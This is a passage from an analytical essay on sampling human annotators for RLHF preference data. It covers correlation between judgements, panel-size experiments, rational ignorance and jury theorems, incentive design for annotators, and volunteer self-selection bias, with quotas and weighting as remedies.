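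The calculation assumes that the developer draws people at random, that each makes the same number of judgements, that any two judgements by one person are equally correlated, and that different people's judgements are independent. It also concerns a single average, such as how often the public prefers warmth. Extra judgements from the same people may still help to cover more subjects.

### How correlated are annotators' judgements?

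The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) states that nobody has directly measured how correlated RLHF annotators' judgements are.

Some evidence from rating studies suggests a much higher r. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had produced for a set of sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 29.1 per cent of the variation from random factors. An r of 0.29 would reduce the effective sample size in the example above to about 138 for the pool of 40 and about 3,250 for the pool of 1,000.

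Three annotators are too few to establish the figure reliably, though. Ratings also reflect how strict each person generally is, and strictness cancels out when a person compares two answers. The correlation in preference comparisons may therefore be lower, and it probably varies with the question. People who disagree about politics may consistently judge political prompts differently but judge recipes in much the same way.

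Ignoring the correlation between ratings from the same annotator can create false findings about groups. *Who and What?* (2026) reproduced an analysis of POPQUORN, a dataset of ratings that records annotators' demographics, and then accounted for this correlation. The standard errors became about 3.6 times larger, equivalent to a design effect of about 13. Differences for Black and Hispanic annotators that had looked highly significant in the original analysis were no longer distinguishable from chance. The dataset had too few annotators for the comparison, despite its many ratings.

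Unequal workloads further reduce the information a pool provides. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* suggests using the average number of observations per person when the numbers differ, but this understates the uncertainty when a few people do most of the work. In Anthropic's 2022 pool, about 20 people supplied 80 per cent of the data, or around 4 per cent each. If each person's influence is proportional to the number of comparisons they made, such a dataset cannot provide more information than about 31 equally active people could, however many others shared the remaining 20 per cent.

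Annotators may also resemble one another because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 workers who provide one annotation each and are divided into groups of 200, perhaps by vendor. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, the effective sample size is only 48. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful work can push annotators' preferences in a common direction, for instance towards immediate emotional validation. If 20 per cent of annotations came from people under such stress, and it made them 15 percentage points likelier to choose the validating answer, the overall result would shift by 3 points. Hiring more people under the same conditions would not reduce that shift. The effect of stress is still a hypothesis, and the numbers are illustrative.

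### What happens when a small panel chooses for everyone?

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM, their dataset of ratings from 1,500 people, to test how the size and make-up of a sample affect a decision. They first ranked 21 language models using ratings from the 1,246 participants who had completed a balanced set of conversations. They compared the answers to each opening message in pairs, with up to six pairs per message, and counted ratings within five points of each other as a tie.

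To combine the contests, the researchers imagined starting with one model as the winner, picking a challenger at random, and switching to the challenger with a probability equal to the share of contests it had won against the current winner. After many rounds, each model's score is the proportion of them it spent as the winner. The researchers repeated this calculation 1,000 times, each time with a random sample of 100 participants. The scores were spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so the winner depended heavily on who was in the sample. With very small samples, "almost any model could be highly-ranked".

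This result does not show that 100 people are too few to choose between two answers, because their comparisons were spread over 210 possible pairs of models. On average, only about 13 of the 100 participants had compared any given pair, which gives a margin of error of about 27 points for an even split. In the full group, about 158 people had compared each pair, for a margin of about 8 points.

The ranking also changed with where participants came from. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants than overall. Llama 7B fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa. The regional groups were much smaller than the full sample, so some of this movement may be due to chance.

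In another experiment, Kirk and colleagues let a small panel choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the US sample, and each panel adopted the model that its members rated highest on average. The researchers then checked how well that model suited the whole US sample, as well as non-male participants, non-white participants and people under 45. They found similar results when they repeated the experiment for the United Kingdom.

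Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the wider group rated poorly. Larger panels appeared to be at least as likely as smaller ones to reach any given level of satisfaction. Part of the reason is again that few people in a small panel had rated each model. Participants had rated 14 of the 21 models on average, so in a panel of ten each model had only six or seven raters.

In the same study, panels of 100 people drawn to be all male, all white, or all aged 45 or older tended to make worse choices for the people left out. The all-male panels also did worse than representative ones for the US sample as a whole.

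But the all-white panels appeared to produce higher average satisfaction across the US sample than representative panels of the same size, although non-white participants were worse off. This result counts against defending representative pools on the ground that they raise average satisfaction.

An all-white panel can pick the model with the higher population average more reliably than a representative panel can. Suppose, as an invented example, that three quarters of a population is white. White people rate model X at 70 and model Y at 66, while everyone else rates X at 50 and Y at 60. The population's average is then 65 for X and 64.5 for Y. In a representative panel the two models are nearly tied, so Y often wins by chance. An all-white panel sees a gap of four points and picks X more often. Its choices therefore give the population a slightly higher average rating, but whenever X wins,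 the minority's rating is ten points lower than it would be with Y. Whether the all-white panel is better depends on how much a larger loss for the minority should count against a smaller gain for the majority.

The actual result may not be as meaningful as the example suggests. Kirk and colleagues warn that their samples are too small to be representative in ways they did not measure, and that some differences between panels may be noise. Different groups also talked to the models about different things, so a panel may have chosen a model for being good at its favourite topics. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a real difference in taste. The panels also chose among finished models from 2023, whereas annotators' judgements change how a model behaves.

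No panel of any size could have chosen a model that everyone preferred. Even the best model for the US sample was the participant's top choice only 45 per cent of the time when it was among the models answering an opening message. A larger panel identifies the most popular option more reliably, but doesn't increase the share of people who prefer it.

### Sampling people and issues together

An annotator pool judges a limited set of prompts, but developers want the trained model to behave well on others too. Polling theory deals with choosing people, while *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) offers a theory that covers both the people and the issues they judge.

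In the simplest version, each issue has two possible answers, as when an annotator compares two replies. Issues that matter more are more likely to enter the sample. Each observation is one randomly drawn person's preference on one randomly drawn issue. The training process can produce only certain combinations of answers, a set Qiu calls the candidate space, and it selects the combination that agrees with the most observations. The aim is to agree as often as possible with a random member of the population on a random issue.

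The combination that best fits the sample usually looks better than it is, because it partly fits chance patterns in who answered what. This is called overfitting, and its extent depends on how flexible the candidate space is. Qiu measures flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of issues on which the candidate space includes every possible combination of answers.

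For example, if the developer can only choose between a chatbot that is always warm and one that is always brisk, the VC dimension is 1. The developer can get either tone on a single prompt, but can't make the chatbot warm on one prompt and brisk on another. If the developer can set the tone separately for each of 1,000 prompts, the VC dimension is at least 1,000.

Writing V for the VC dimension, Qiu shows that it is enough to have

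number of pairs ≥ (c / ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here ε is the error the developer will accept, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and c is a constant. If the sample is this large, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the agreement measured in the sample is within ε of the true agreement for every available combination at once. The true agreement of the selected combination is then within 2ε of the best available.

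Halving the error takes about four times as much data, as in an ordinary poll, or slightly more here because of the logarithm. Doubling the flexibility takes slightly more than twice as much data. For a fixed number of issues whose relationships are unknown, another of Qiu's bounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of issues. Fewer observations may be enough if opinions on one issue help predict opinions on others.

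This theorem is sometimes a reason to want many people and many issues, but it does not set a separate minimum for each. Its sample size is the number of person-issue pairs, and it assumes that both the person and the issue are drawn afresh for each pair. Ten thousand pairs drawn this way from a large country would come from almost 10,000 different people. Forty annotators making 1,000 judgements each would produce 40,000 pairs, but the guarantee would not apply because the people are not drawn afresh for each judgement.

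The number of people and the number of prompts both matter. If 40,000 people all judge the same two replies, the developer learns the public's preference between them to within half a percentage point but learns nothing about any other prompt. Having one person judge 40,000 prompts reveals a great deal about that person's preferences but little about the public's. A useful dataset lies somewhere between these extremes, but Qiu's bound does not determine where.

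The bound also doesn't give an actual number of people, because c is unspecified. For large neural networks, bounds of this type tend to be far higher than the amount of data training needs in practice. Qiu's target is average agreement, so a model could score well even if the same minority lost on every issue.

### More people per item, or more items?

Most of the experimental evidence on how to divide a budget between people and prompts comes from evaluation, where researchers use human judgements to compare two systems. Training has a different aim, so these results apply to it only by analogy.

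Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for evaluation. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that one model is better, researchers need about 2.63/d² independent judgements, where d is the difference between the better model's win rate and 50 per cent. A model that wins 56 per cent of the time needs about 731 judgements, and one that wins 55 per cent needs about 1,050. Many chatbot comparisons have small margins, and Lee argues that an inconclusive result often means the study was too small.

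Lee's rule and the design effect together show how far extra judgements per person can make up for having fewer people. Suppose researchers need the equivalent of 731 independent judgements and r is 0.05. They could ask 731 people for one judgement each, or 54 people for 40 each (2,160 in total). With 37 people, they would need about 1,540 each, or about 57,000 in total. With 36 people, no number of judgements would be enough.

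Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, collected ratings of computer-written summaries from 60 annotators for each task and used them to simulate studies with different designs. When just three annotators judged summaries of all 100 documents, standard statistical tests showed a difference between equally good systems about 40 per cent of the time, when the rate should have been 5 per cent. This happened because the tests treated each annotator's ratings as independent. A correct analysis avoided these false alarms, but with so few annotators it often missed real differences.

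Steen and Markert found that, for a fixed number of judgements, rankings of summarization systems were more reliable when one annotator judged each summary than when several did. Annotators disagreed considerably, but their differences averaged out over many people and documents.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a simulation to real datasets of offensive and toxic comments, then compared a model that matched human ratings with a slightly worse one. For many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item were too few to tell the models apart reliably. With 1,000 items, one measure needed at least 25 ratings per item. On a fixed budget, collecting more ratings on fewer items, up to 100 each, could make the comparison more sensitive.

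The two studies used ratings for different purposes. Steen and Markert wanted each system's average score, so errors on individual summaries could cancel out. Homan and colleagues compared a model's output with human opinion on each item, so they needed a good estimate of that opinion for every item. When opinion on an item is evenly divided, the margin of error is about 44 percentage points with five people, about 31 with ten, and about 10 with 100. Even in the simulations by Homan and colleagues, though, the best balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item depended on the measure. When they counted only how many items each model won, more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

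Those simulations treated all ratings as independent. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) kept track of which person gave which rating. One of their datasets contained social media comments in batches of 20, with the same people rating a whole batch. Preserving this structure raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures, including accuracy, and to 1,000 on three others.

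Accounting for individual raters also increased the number of people needed per item on some measures. For average error, the best number rose from 9 to 20 in the social media data, and from 40 to 100 in a set of 350 chatbot conversations. But for accuracy in the social media data, one rating per comment was still best. Pandita and colleagues recommend that builders of evaluation datasets seriously consider having more annotators rate each item.

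With very few annotators, one person can decide the result. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, leaving out one of the three annotators changed the winning model in two of three cases. Claude 3 Haiku came first without one annotator and last without another.

There is less evidence about training. Homan and colleagues mention a 2014 study by Lin, Mausam and Weld which suggested that, for training data, labelling more items once is more useful than labelling the same items repeatedly. That study predates RLHF, but its reasoning still applies if the developer wants a reward model that predicts the average preference on new prompts. The model learns something from each new prompt, and different annotators' quirks can cancel out across the dataset. The prompts then need to be divided among many annotators, since a thousand prompts judged by one person reflect only that person's taste.

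One judgement per prompt cannot show whether people disagree about that prompt. To measure disagreement, a developer could have most prompts judged once, with each annotator judging a modest number, and have many people judge each prompt in a smaller set. Meta's Community Alignment dataset has a similar design, with at least ten judgements on more than 2,500 of its prompts. Ten people are enough to show that opinion is divided, but distinguishing a 60-40 split from a 75-25 split takes closer to 100.

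## Can a pool be too large for its members to judge carefully?

A larger pool always reduces sampling error. But each member has less influence on the result, and people with little influence may not bother to think carefully. Some advocates of government by lottery therefore want an upper limit on the size of a panel, though they don't base the sizes they suggest on a calculation of where attention starts to fail. The argument for a limit is weaker still for annotators, because they have little personal stake in the trained model even when the pool is small.

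### Rational ignorance

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained why voters might sensibly know very little about politics. Learning about the candidates takes time, and it affects the result only if the voter's own ballot decides the election. Otherwise the same candidate wins whatever the voter has learned. For someone who cares only about their own gain, studying pays only if

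chance of deciding the outcome × benefit of the better outcome > cost of studying.

Rational ignorance means not studying because the expected gain is too small. Suppose the better candidate is worth $1,000 to a voter, and identifying that candidate takes a weekend the voter values at $200. Studying is worthwhile only if the voter's chance of deciding the election is above 20 per cent. With a million voters, that chance is below 0.1 per cent, so the expected gain is less than $1. The gain is even smaller if the voter might have picked the better candidate without studying.

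The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that the same logic need not make voting pointless, because voting takes far less time and energy than learning about politics. On his account, it can be rational to vote without studying. Panel members could likewise attend every session without reading the papers.

### The chance of deciding the outcome

When an odd number of people choose between two options, one person's vote decides the result if everyone else splits evenly. *How much does a vote count?* (Gelman and Katz, 2001) calculates how often this happens if everybody votes by tossing a fair coin. On a panel of nine, the other eight can vote in 256 ways, and 70 of these are four against four, so the chance is 27 per cent. For a panel of n people, the chance is approximately √(2/(πn)).

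A fair coin is the most favourable case. If each person instead chooses the first option with probability p, the formula is multiplied by (4p(1 − p))^(n/2). For a 55–45 split, this factor is about 0.61 with 100 people, 0.22 with 300 and 0.007 with 1,000. With a million people, it is less than 10^−2000.

People rarely know the split in advance, though. Gelman and Katz show that when the split is uncertain, the chance of deciding a large vote falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. In one of their examples, 10,000 people vote and one side is forecast to get 54 per cent, with a standard error of 3 points. A single voter's chance of deciding the result is then about 1 in 1,800. (The figure printed in the paper is ten times too high.) The third column below similarly assumes that members expect an even split but would not be surprised if it were five points off.

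| People voting | Every vote a coin flip | Expected split 50–50, standard deviation 5 points | Known split 55–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| 300 | 4.6% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.0008% | Effectively zero |

Putting the coin-flip formula into Downs's inequality gives the largest panel whose members would still find it worth studying:

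largest n = (2/π) × (benefit / cost)².

For the voter with a benefit of $1,000 and a cost of $200, the limit is 15 people. If the benefit were $10,000, the limit would be about 1,590, so ten times the benefit allows a panel about a hundred times as large. Under Downs's argument, there is therefore no single maximum size for every panel, because the limit depends on what is at stake for the members and how much work the question takes.

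### From ignorant voters to a maximum panel size

In *The Blind Break and the Invisible Hand, Part 2*, Keith Sutherland, a political theorist who favours juries chosen by lot, imagines a whole country required to attend a debate and then vote. Most people would doze or play with their phones, because one vote would make so little difference. The state could force them to listen by setting an exam and executing anyone who failed. Sutherland argues that a liberal society would do better to draw a sample large enough to be representative but small enough for its members to pay attention.

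Sutherland mentions a sample of "(say) 300" in that essay but does not derive the number. In his doctoral thesis, *Election by Lot and the Democratic Diarchy* (Sutherland, 2017), he writes that a larger jury is better until it crosses the threshold for rational ignorance, but he does not say where that threshold is. He does calculate minimum sizes, based on sampling error. To settle a question with 99.9 per cent confidence, a jury needs 271 people if the public divides 60–40, 1,083 if it divides 55–45 and 6,766 if it divides 52–48. Other suggestions are also round numbers. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed perhaps 1,000 citizens, and *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* proposes 500 to 1,000.

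The two limits conflict on close questions. Sutherland's figure for a 52–48 split is 6,766 people, but each would have at most a 1 per cent chance of deciding the vote. If members stop listening once a jury reaches about 300 people, no single jury could settle a close question both attentively and accurately.

The best evidence that ordinary people will study for a panel comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin invented. *Nation in a Room* describes a national poll as a weekend gathering of 300 to 500 randomly chosen people. They receive balanced briefing papers, talk in groups of about 15 with a trained moderator, question experts, and retake the survey they took at the start. Fishkin thinks the gathering is small enough for participants to believe their voices matter. In a 2003 poll on American foreign policy, the share who knew that foreign aid was 1 per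 cent of the federal budget or less rose from 19 to 64 per cent, and the majority view changed from cutting aid to increasing it.

These results show that a panel of several hundred can learn a lot, but not that its size was the reason. The organisers also paid expenses and a fee, supplied the facts and put each person in a small group. To isolate the effect of size, they would have to treat a panel of 3,000 the same way. In *Deliberative polling*, Fishkin says that each person's views matter in the small group as well as in the final result, and the small group would be no bigger if the panel were ten times as large.

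Participants also do not seem to need a real decision to make. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes an online deliberative poll that ended without a vote because no political authority was waiting for one. Participants still gave up their time to discuss proposals for reforming democracy, even though they had no chance of deciding anything.

Motivation is not enough for careful judgement either. Before a Danish poll on adopting the euro, Fishkin's team tested people who had already agreed to take part. Supporters and opponents of the euro had each mostly learned facts that helped their own side. This gap in knowledge closed only by the end of the weekend, after they had discussed the question with each other.

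Trial juries are a weaker comparison. Somin tentatively concludes that jurors are probably better than voters at acquiring knowledge and using it rationally, although ignorance sometimes affects their verdicts. A juror has much more influence than a voter, but also has to sit through the evidence. In a post for Reason, Somin argues that choosing political decision-makers by lottery is unlikely to cure public ignorance.

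### Formal models of the best size

Researchers have also tried to calculate how many representatives a country should have. Their answers range from a few hundred to a large part of the population, because they disagree about what a representative does.

*The Size of National Assemblies* (Taagepera, 1972) treats a parliament as a communication network. If P politically active people elect A members, each member has about P/A constituents to hear from. The assembly contains about A²/2 pairs of members who might talk to each other. Taagepera assumes that each member has to follow all those conversations and works best when following them takes as much effort as hearing from constituents. Setting P/A equal to A²/2 gives A³ = 2P. If half the population is politically active, the best size is the cube root of the population, or about 630 members for 250 million people.

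This cube-root rule fits the sizes of real parliaments in the 1960s fairly well, but Taagepera says the argument is not a proof. *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress* (Revel, Lin and Halpern, 2021) reports that Margaritondo later found a flaw in the argument and argued for the square root instead, which would be on the order of 16,000 members. Neither version limits the size of an annotator pool, since annotators have no constituents and usually don't confer.

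Revel and colleagues instead aim to maximise the chance that a majority picks the right one of two options. They assume that one option is right, that members vote independently, and that somebody can identify the most competent people in the country. If competence is spread evenly from people who are always wrong to people who are always right, the best congress contains between 17 and 50 per cent of the population, or at least 43 million members in a country of 250 million. Even when the first members are nearly infallible, adding slightly less reliable people keeps improving the majority's accuracy.

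The model leaves out the effort of paying attention and assumes that a person is just as competent in a congress of 43 million as in one of 43, which Downs would deny. Including costs greatly changes the best size. Revel and colleagues cite work by Magdon-Ismail and Xia in which the best size grows no faster than the logarithm of the population when a larger congress costs more. They also cite a model by Auriol and Gary-Bobo that is closer to an annotator pool, because it draws representatives at random and assumes they have preferences rather than a right answer to find. In that model, the best size is proportional to the square root of the population.

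### A few careful judges or many careless ones

The case for large groups goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that an odd number of people vote independently between two options, one of which is right, and that each person has the same probability p of choosing the right one. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100 per cent if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below one half.

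A large pool can be less accurate than a small one if its members judge less carefully. If 11 people study a question and are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 92 per cent of the time. If 301 people skim it and are each right 52 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 76 per cent of the time. It would take about 1,250 skimmers to match the 11 careful people.

Members of a pool of 301 don't have to be nearly as careful as members of a pool of 11. The larger pool's majority is as accurate as the smaller pool's if each member is right about 54 per cent of the time, and more accurate if each is right 55 per cent of the time. A majority's accuracy depends approximately on (p − ½) × √n, where p is each member's chance of being right and n is the number of members, so the larger pool is less accurate only if p − ½ shrinks faster than √n grows.

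Downs's argument can be combined with this rule by assuming, for illustration, that a member's advantage over guessing is proportional to their chance of deciding the vote. If every vote is a coin flip, that chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the panel's size. This cancels the benefit of adding members, so a panel of 1,000 is no more accurate than a panel of 100. If the split is uncertain, the chance falls faster, and the larger panel is less accurate.

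People who put in almost no effort may still do slightly better than chance. If 10,001 people are each right 52 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Very large panels can therefore be accurate even if hardly anyone judges carefully, as long as their mistakes are independent. That condition is hard to meet when people skim, because they may all rely on the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer. If the shortcut makes each person right only 48 per cent of the time, a majority of 301 is right just 24 per cent of the time, and adding more people makes the majority less accurate.

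Many preference judgements have no right answer, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Carelessness still makes the pool less reliable, though extra people can offset this if the careless choices are random. Suppose 60 per cent of the public would prefer the warm reply after reading both replies properly, but half the annotators choose at random. The expected result moves from 60–40 to 55–45. The warm reply still tends to win, but a pool of 300 is only about as good at finding the majority as 75 careful annotators. If the inattentive half all picked the longer reply, the pool could report the wrong majority however large it was.

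### Duty, expression and concern for others

Many political scientists think that Downs misunderstood why people vote. In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term to Downs's calculation for the satisfaction of doing one's duty, which does not depend on the number of voters. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky later argued that voting is largely expressive, more like cheering for a team than choosing an investment. On their view, people still have a reason to vote when the electorate is large.

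Both theories explain why people vote in large elections, but they differ on whether those people will be informed. Someone who feels obliged to vote well will study even when the panel is large, though someone who feels obliged only to turn up may not. An expressive voter can show support without knowing much about what they are supporting, so on this view ignorance could be common in a small panel too.

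Concern for other people also weakens the case for limiting the pool's size. In Gelman's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that in a simple majority election that isn't a foregone conclusion, a voter's chance of deciding the result can't be much lower than 1 in n, where n is the number of voters. The total benefit to the public grows with the number of people affected, so for a voter who cares about everyone, the larger benefit roughly offsets the smaller chance. Gelman agrees that voting can be rational for such a person when the election is close and the stakes are high, even though he estimated that an average American had only about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election.

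This reasoning is much stronger for a panel, since the public benefits just as much from a good decision by a few hundred people as from one by everybody. Suppose a good decision is worth $1 to each of 250 million people. Even on a panel of 10,000 members who expect a roughly even split, as in the third column of the table, each member has about a 0.08 per cent chance of deciding the result, so the expected public benefit of one member's vote is about $200,000. A member who valued strangers' gains at a thousandth of their own would still have as much reason to find out which option was better as if they stood to gain $200 themselves. Even slightly public-spirited people could therefore take panels of several thousand seriously, provided they believe someone will act on the result.

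### What makes annotators careful?

A hired annotator's pay doesn't depend on whether the trained model turns out better. If a better chatbot is worth $10 to the annotator, even complete control over the result would be worth only $10 of extra effort. Downs's inequality therefore predicts ignorance in a pool of 11 almost as readily as in a pool of 3,000. Paid annotators who are careful are probably motivated by pay, interest in the work, conscience or a wish to keep the job.

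Unlike a voter, an annotator can decide a result alone. In most of the InstructGPT data, only one person chose the label for each pair. But each label has little effect on the model, and the average annotator in Meta's Community Alignment dataset supplied only about 0.03 per cent of its comparisons.

A reward model's scores are fitted to all the judgements, so each judgement moves them slightly, and there is usually no tie to break. If 73 of 100 people prefer the warm reply to the panicking speaker, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put that reply 0.99 ahead. If one of the 73 changes sides, the lead falls to 0.94. With 1,000 people and the same split, one change reduces the lead by only about 0.005. A vote has a small chance of deciding the result, while a judgement almost certainly changes the scores, but only by a tiny amount. Influence shrinks in both cases as the pool grows, but annotators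 who don't know the pool's size can't adjust their effort to it.

Pool size is more likely to affect care through the budget. Suppose a developer wants 40,000 comparisons and each annotator needs two hours of training at $20 an hour. Training 40 people costs $1,600, while training 1,000 costs $40,000. On a fixed budget, the larger pool may get less training or lower pay. A developer can also supervise only so many people, which is partly why OpenAI kept its 2022 pool small. But each person in a pool of 40 would have to make 1,000 comparisons instead of 40, and may judge badly when tired or bored.

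Developers can also pay annotators for care directly, for example with a bonus each time they match a hidden reference answer. This works well if the reference answer is a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, because an annotator who checks the dose will match it more often than one who clicks at random, who will be right only half the time.

On questions of taste, the same bonus can reward dishonesty. An annotator may prefer the brisk reply but expect the checker to prefer the warm one 73 per cent of the time. By that estimate, reporting "warm" has a 73 per cent chance of earning the bonus, compared with 27 per cent for answering honestly. If everyone in the pool expects the same and cares only about the money, they will all report "warm". A 73–27 split then looks unanimous, even though the pool's demographics are as representative as before. Paying annotators for agreeing with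 each other creates the same problem whenever they can guess what the majority thinks.

Admission tests like those of OpenAI and PLLuM can have a similar effect, because candidates who want the job have a reason to guess what the researchers or experts would say. It is safer to use questions with clear answers to check that annotators have read the material, and to pay them the same whichever reply they prefer. This would discourage random clicking without penalising minority tastes, though it would not make anyone think deeply about tone.

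### Would many small panels help?

Dividing a large panel does not necessarily give its members more influence. Sutherland suggests settling a question as close as the Brexit referendum by holding eight or ten parallel juries of 1,000 and adding up their votes. But since only the total counts, a member of one of eight such juries has the same chance of deciding the result as a member of a single jury of 8,000.

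Letting each small panel cast a single vote lowers each member's chance of deciding the result. Gelman and Katz prove that when everyone votes by coin flip, no way of grouping voters gives them a higher average chance than simple majority rule. With 315 people voting together, each has about a 4.5 per cent chance. If they form 21 panels of 15, a member's vote decides the result only when the other 14 members and the other 20 panels both split evenly, which happens about 3.7 per cent of the time.

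Small groups may still help for reasons other than the chance of casting a deciding vote. People might prepare because 14 others expect to hear from them. In *What Sortition Can and Cannot Do*, Sutherland reports that group discussion works with at most 12 to 24 people, far fewer than a representative sample needs. He is wary of letting a jury talk at all, because persuasive members would gain more than an equal say. A participant in the online debate *On the legitimacy of citizen assemblies* suggests dividing a jury of 500 into 50 independent groups of ten, which would stop one forceful speaker from swaying the whole jury.

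A developer could put 1,000 annotators into 40 teams of 25, each with a supervisor who answers questions and gives feedback, but annotators may learn their supervisor's taste. If this led to a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a team, 1,000 annotators making one judgement each would provide only as much information as about 294 independent annotators. Supervisors could reduce this risk by explaining the task without commenting on preferences.

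Splitting a pool into panels increases each member's influence if each panel decides its own questions. If 3,000 people form ten panels of 300 and each panel settles a tenth of the issues, a member's chance of casting the deciding vote, when the others are equally likely to vote either way, rises from about 1.5 to 4.6 per cent. Members also have only a tenth as many issues to study. However, the margin of error on each issue grows from 1.8 to 5.7 percentage points.

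## Which people should be in the pool, and how should they be chosen?

A developer first has to decide which population the pool should match. Quotas, weights and lotteries can then make a pool of volunteers match a census on chosen traits, but they can't make volunteers think like people who would never sign up. Recruiting more volunteers doesn't fix this either, because a larger pool reduces only the error that comes from chance. An early experiment that trained models on data from a panel drawn by lottery had promising results, though the panel's demographic make-up probably explains only a small part of them.

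### How volunteering biases a pool

Annotators select themselves when they join a platform such as Prolific, choose a task and decide whether to return. People who enjoy using chatbots are probably more likely to do all three. In PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected through Prolific, 84 per cent of participants reported having used a language model before, either directly or inside another product. Matching a sample to the census on age, ethnicity and gender does not show whether such users are overrepresented.

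The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the resulting error. Suppose each of N people either prefers the warm reply to the panicking speaker (1) or the brisk one (0), and n of them volunteer. Then

volunteers' average − population's average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is n/N, the fraction of the population that volunteers, σ is the standard deviation of opinion (0.5 if the population is evenly divided), and ρ is the correlation between volunteering and opinion across the whole population. The formula is exact because it is just the error rewritten, but it assumes that people report their opinions correctly. In a random sample, ρ is typically about 1/√N, or 0.00006 for 250 million people.

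Suppose a million people volunteer from an evenly divided population of 250 million, and ρ is 0.005. Then f is 0.004, (1 − f)/f is 249, and the error is 0.005 × √249 × 0.5, or 3.9 percentage points. The margin of error for a million randomly chosen people would be 0.1 points. Meng's version of the effective sample size counts this bias as well as chance error:

effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ² = 1/249 × 40,000 ≈ 160.

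In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that about 43 in every 10,000 people who prefer warmth volunteer, compared with about 37 in every 10,000 of the others. A recruiter would be unlikely to notice a difference this small. If these two rates stayed in the same proportion, 300 volunteers would be about as informative as 105 randomly chosen people, and 1,500 volunteers about as informative as 145. No number of volunteers would be more informative than about 160 randomly chosen people, so there would be little point in recruiting more than a few hundred.

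Real surveys have had correlations of this size. Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump in a large survey of the 2016 US election. With that correlation, the answers of 2.3 million people are only as accurate as those of about 400 chosen at random. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found the same pattern in a 2024 election survey. The survey's estimates of Trump's vote were within the normal range of error in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but were off by more than 10 standard errors in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas. The bias remained even though the organisers had matched the sample to the population.

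*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records from 2021. Both surveys overestimated the share of adults who had received a first dose. The survey that typically had 25,000 respondents was less accurate than the one with 2,700.

*Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that ρ leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias. It also argues that ρ doesn't help researchers judge whether a survey is good enough for tracking trends. The second point matters for annotation because a biased pool could still show reliably that people prefer a new model to the old one, as long as volunteers and non-volunteers react to the change in the same way.

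A developer cannot estimate ρ from the pool itself, because everyone in it volunteered. Pollsters can calculate ρ after an election, when they learn the true result. Nobody counts how many people in the country prefer warm replies, so a developer can only guess at ρ from similar surveys and try to recruit in a way that keeps it small.

### Quotas, weights and lotteries

A quota sets how many people from each group a pool must contain. The developer multiplies the group's share of the population by the size of the pool and allows some leeway. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 40-person panel that must include between 19 and 21 women. The recruiter turns away further women once there are 21, but can still fill the women's places with whoever applies first.

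Most quotas also cover one trait at a time, so a pool can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but the wrong number of young women (*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, 2020). Adding a quota for every combination soon becomes impossible because the number of quotas can grow exponentially with the number of traits (*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, 2024). Seven traits with four categories each have 16,384 combinations, so most would be empty in any affordable pool.

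Weighting corrects for an unbalanced pool after the judgements have been collected. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Suppose 60 per cent of a population has no degree, but only 60 of the 300 people in the pool (20 per cent) have none. Each of those 60 gets a weight of 0.6/0.2, or 3, and each of the 240 graduates gets 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If 70 per cent of the non-graduates and 50 per cent of the graduates prefer warmth, the unweighted result is 54 per cent and the weighted result is 62 per cent.

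Weighting makes the result less precise because it now depends heavily on 60 people. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 300²/600, or 150, so the weighted pool of 300 is about as precise as an unweighted pool of half the size. Capping the largest weights would recover some precision but bring back some of the bias. Weighting also assumes that the 60 non-graduates who volunteered think like those who didn't. If the volunteers are unusually keen on chatbots, weighting triples the influence of their enthusiasm.

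Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to recommend policy, choose members by sortition under quotas. They invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and some agree to take part. Graduates and some other groups are usually overrepresented among these volunteers. A computer program then picks a panel by lottery from those that meet the quotas.

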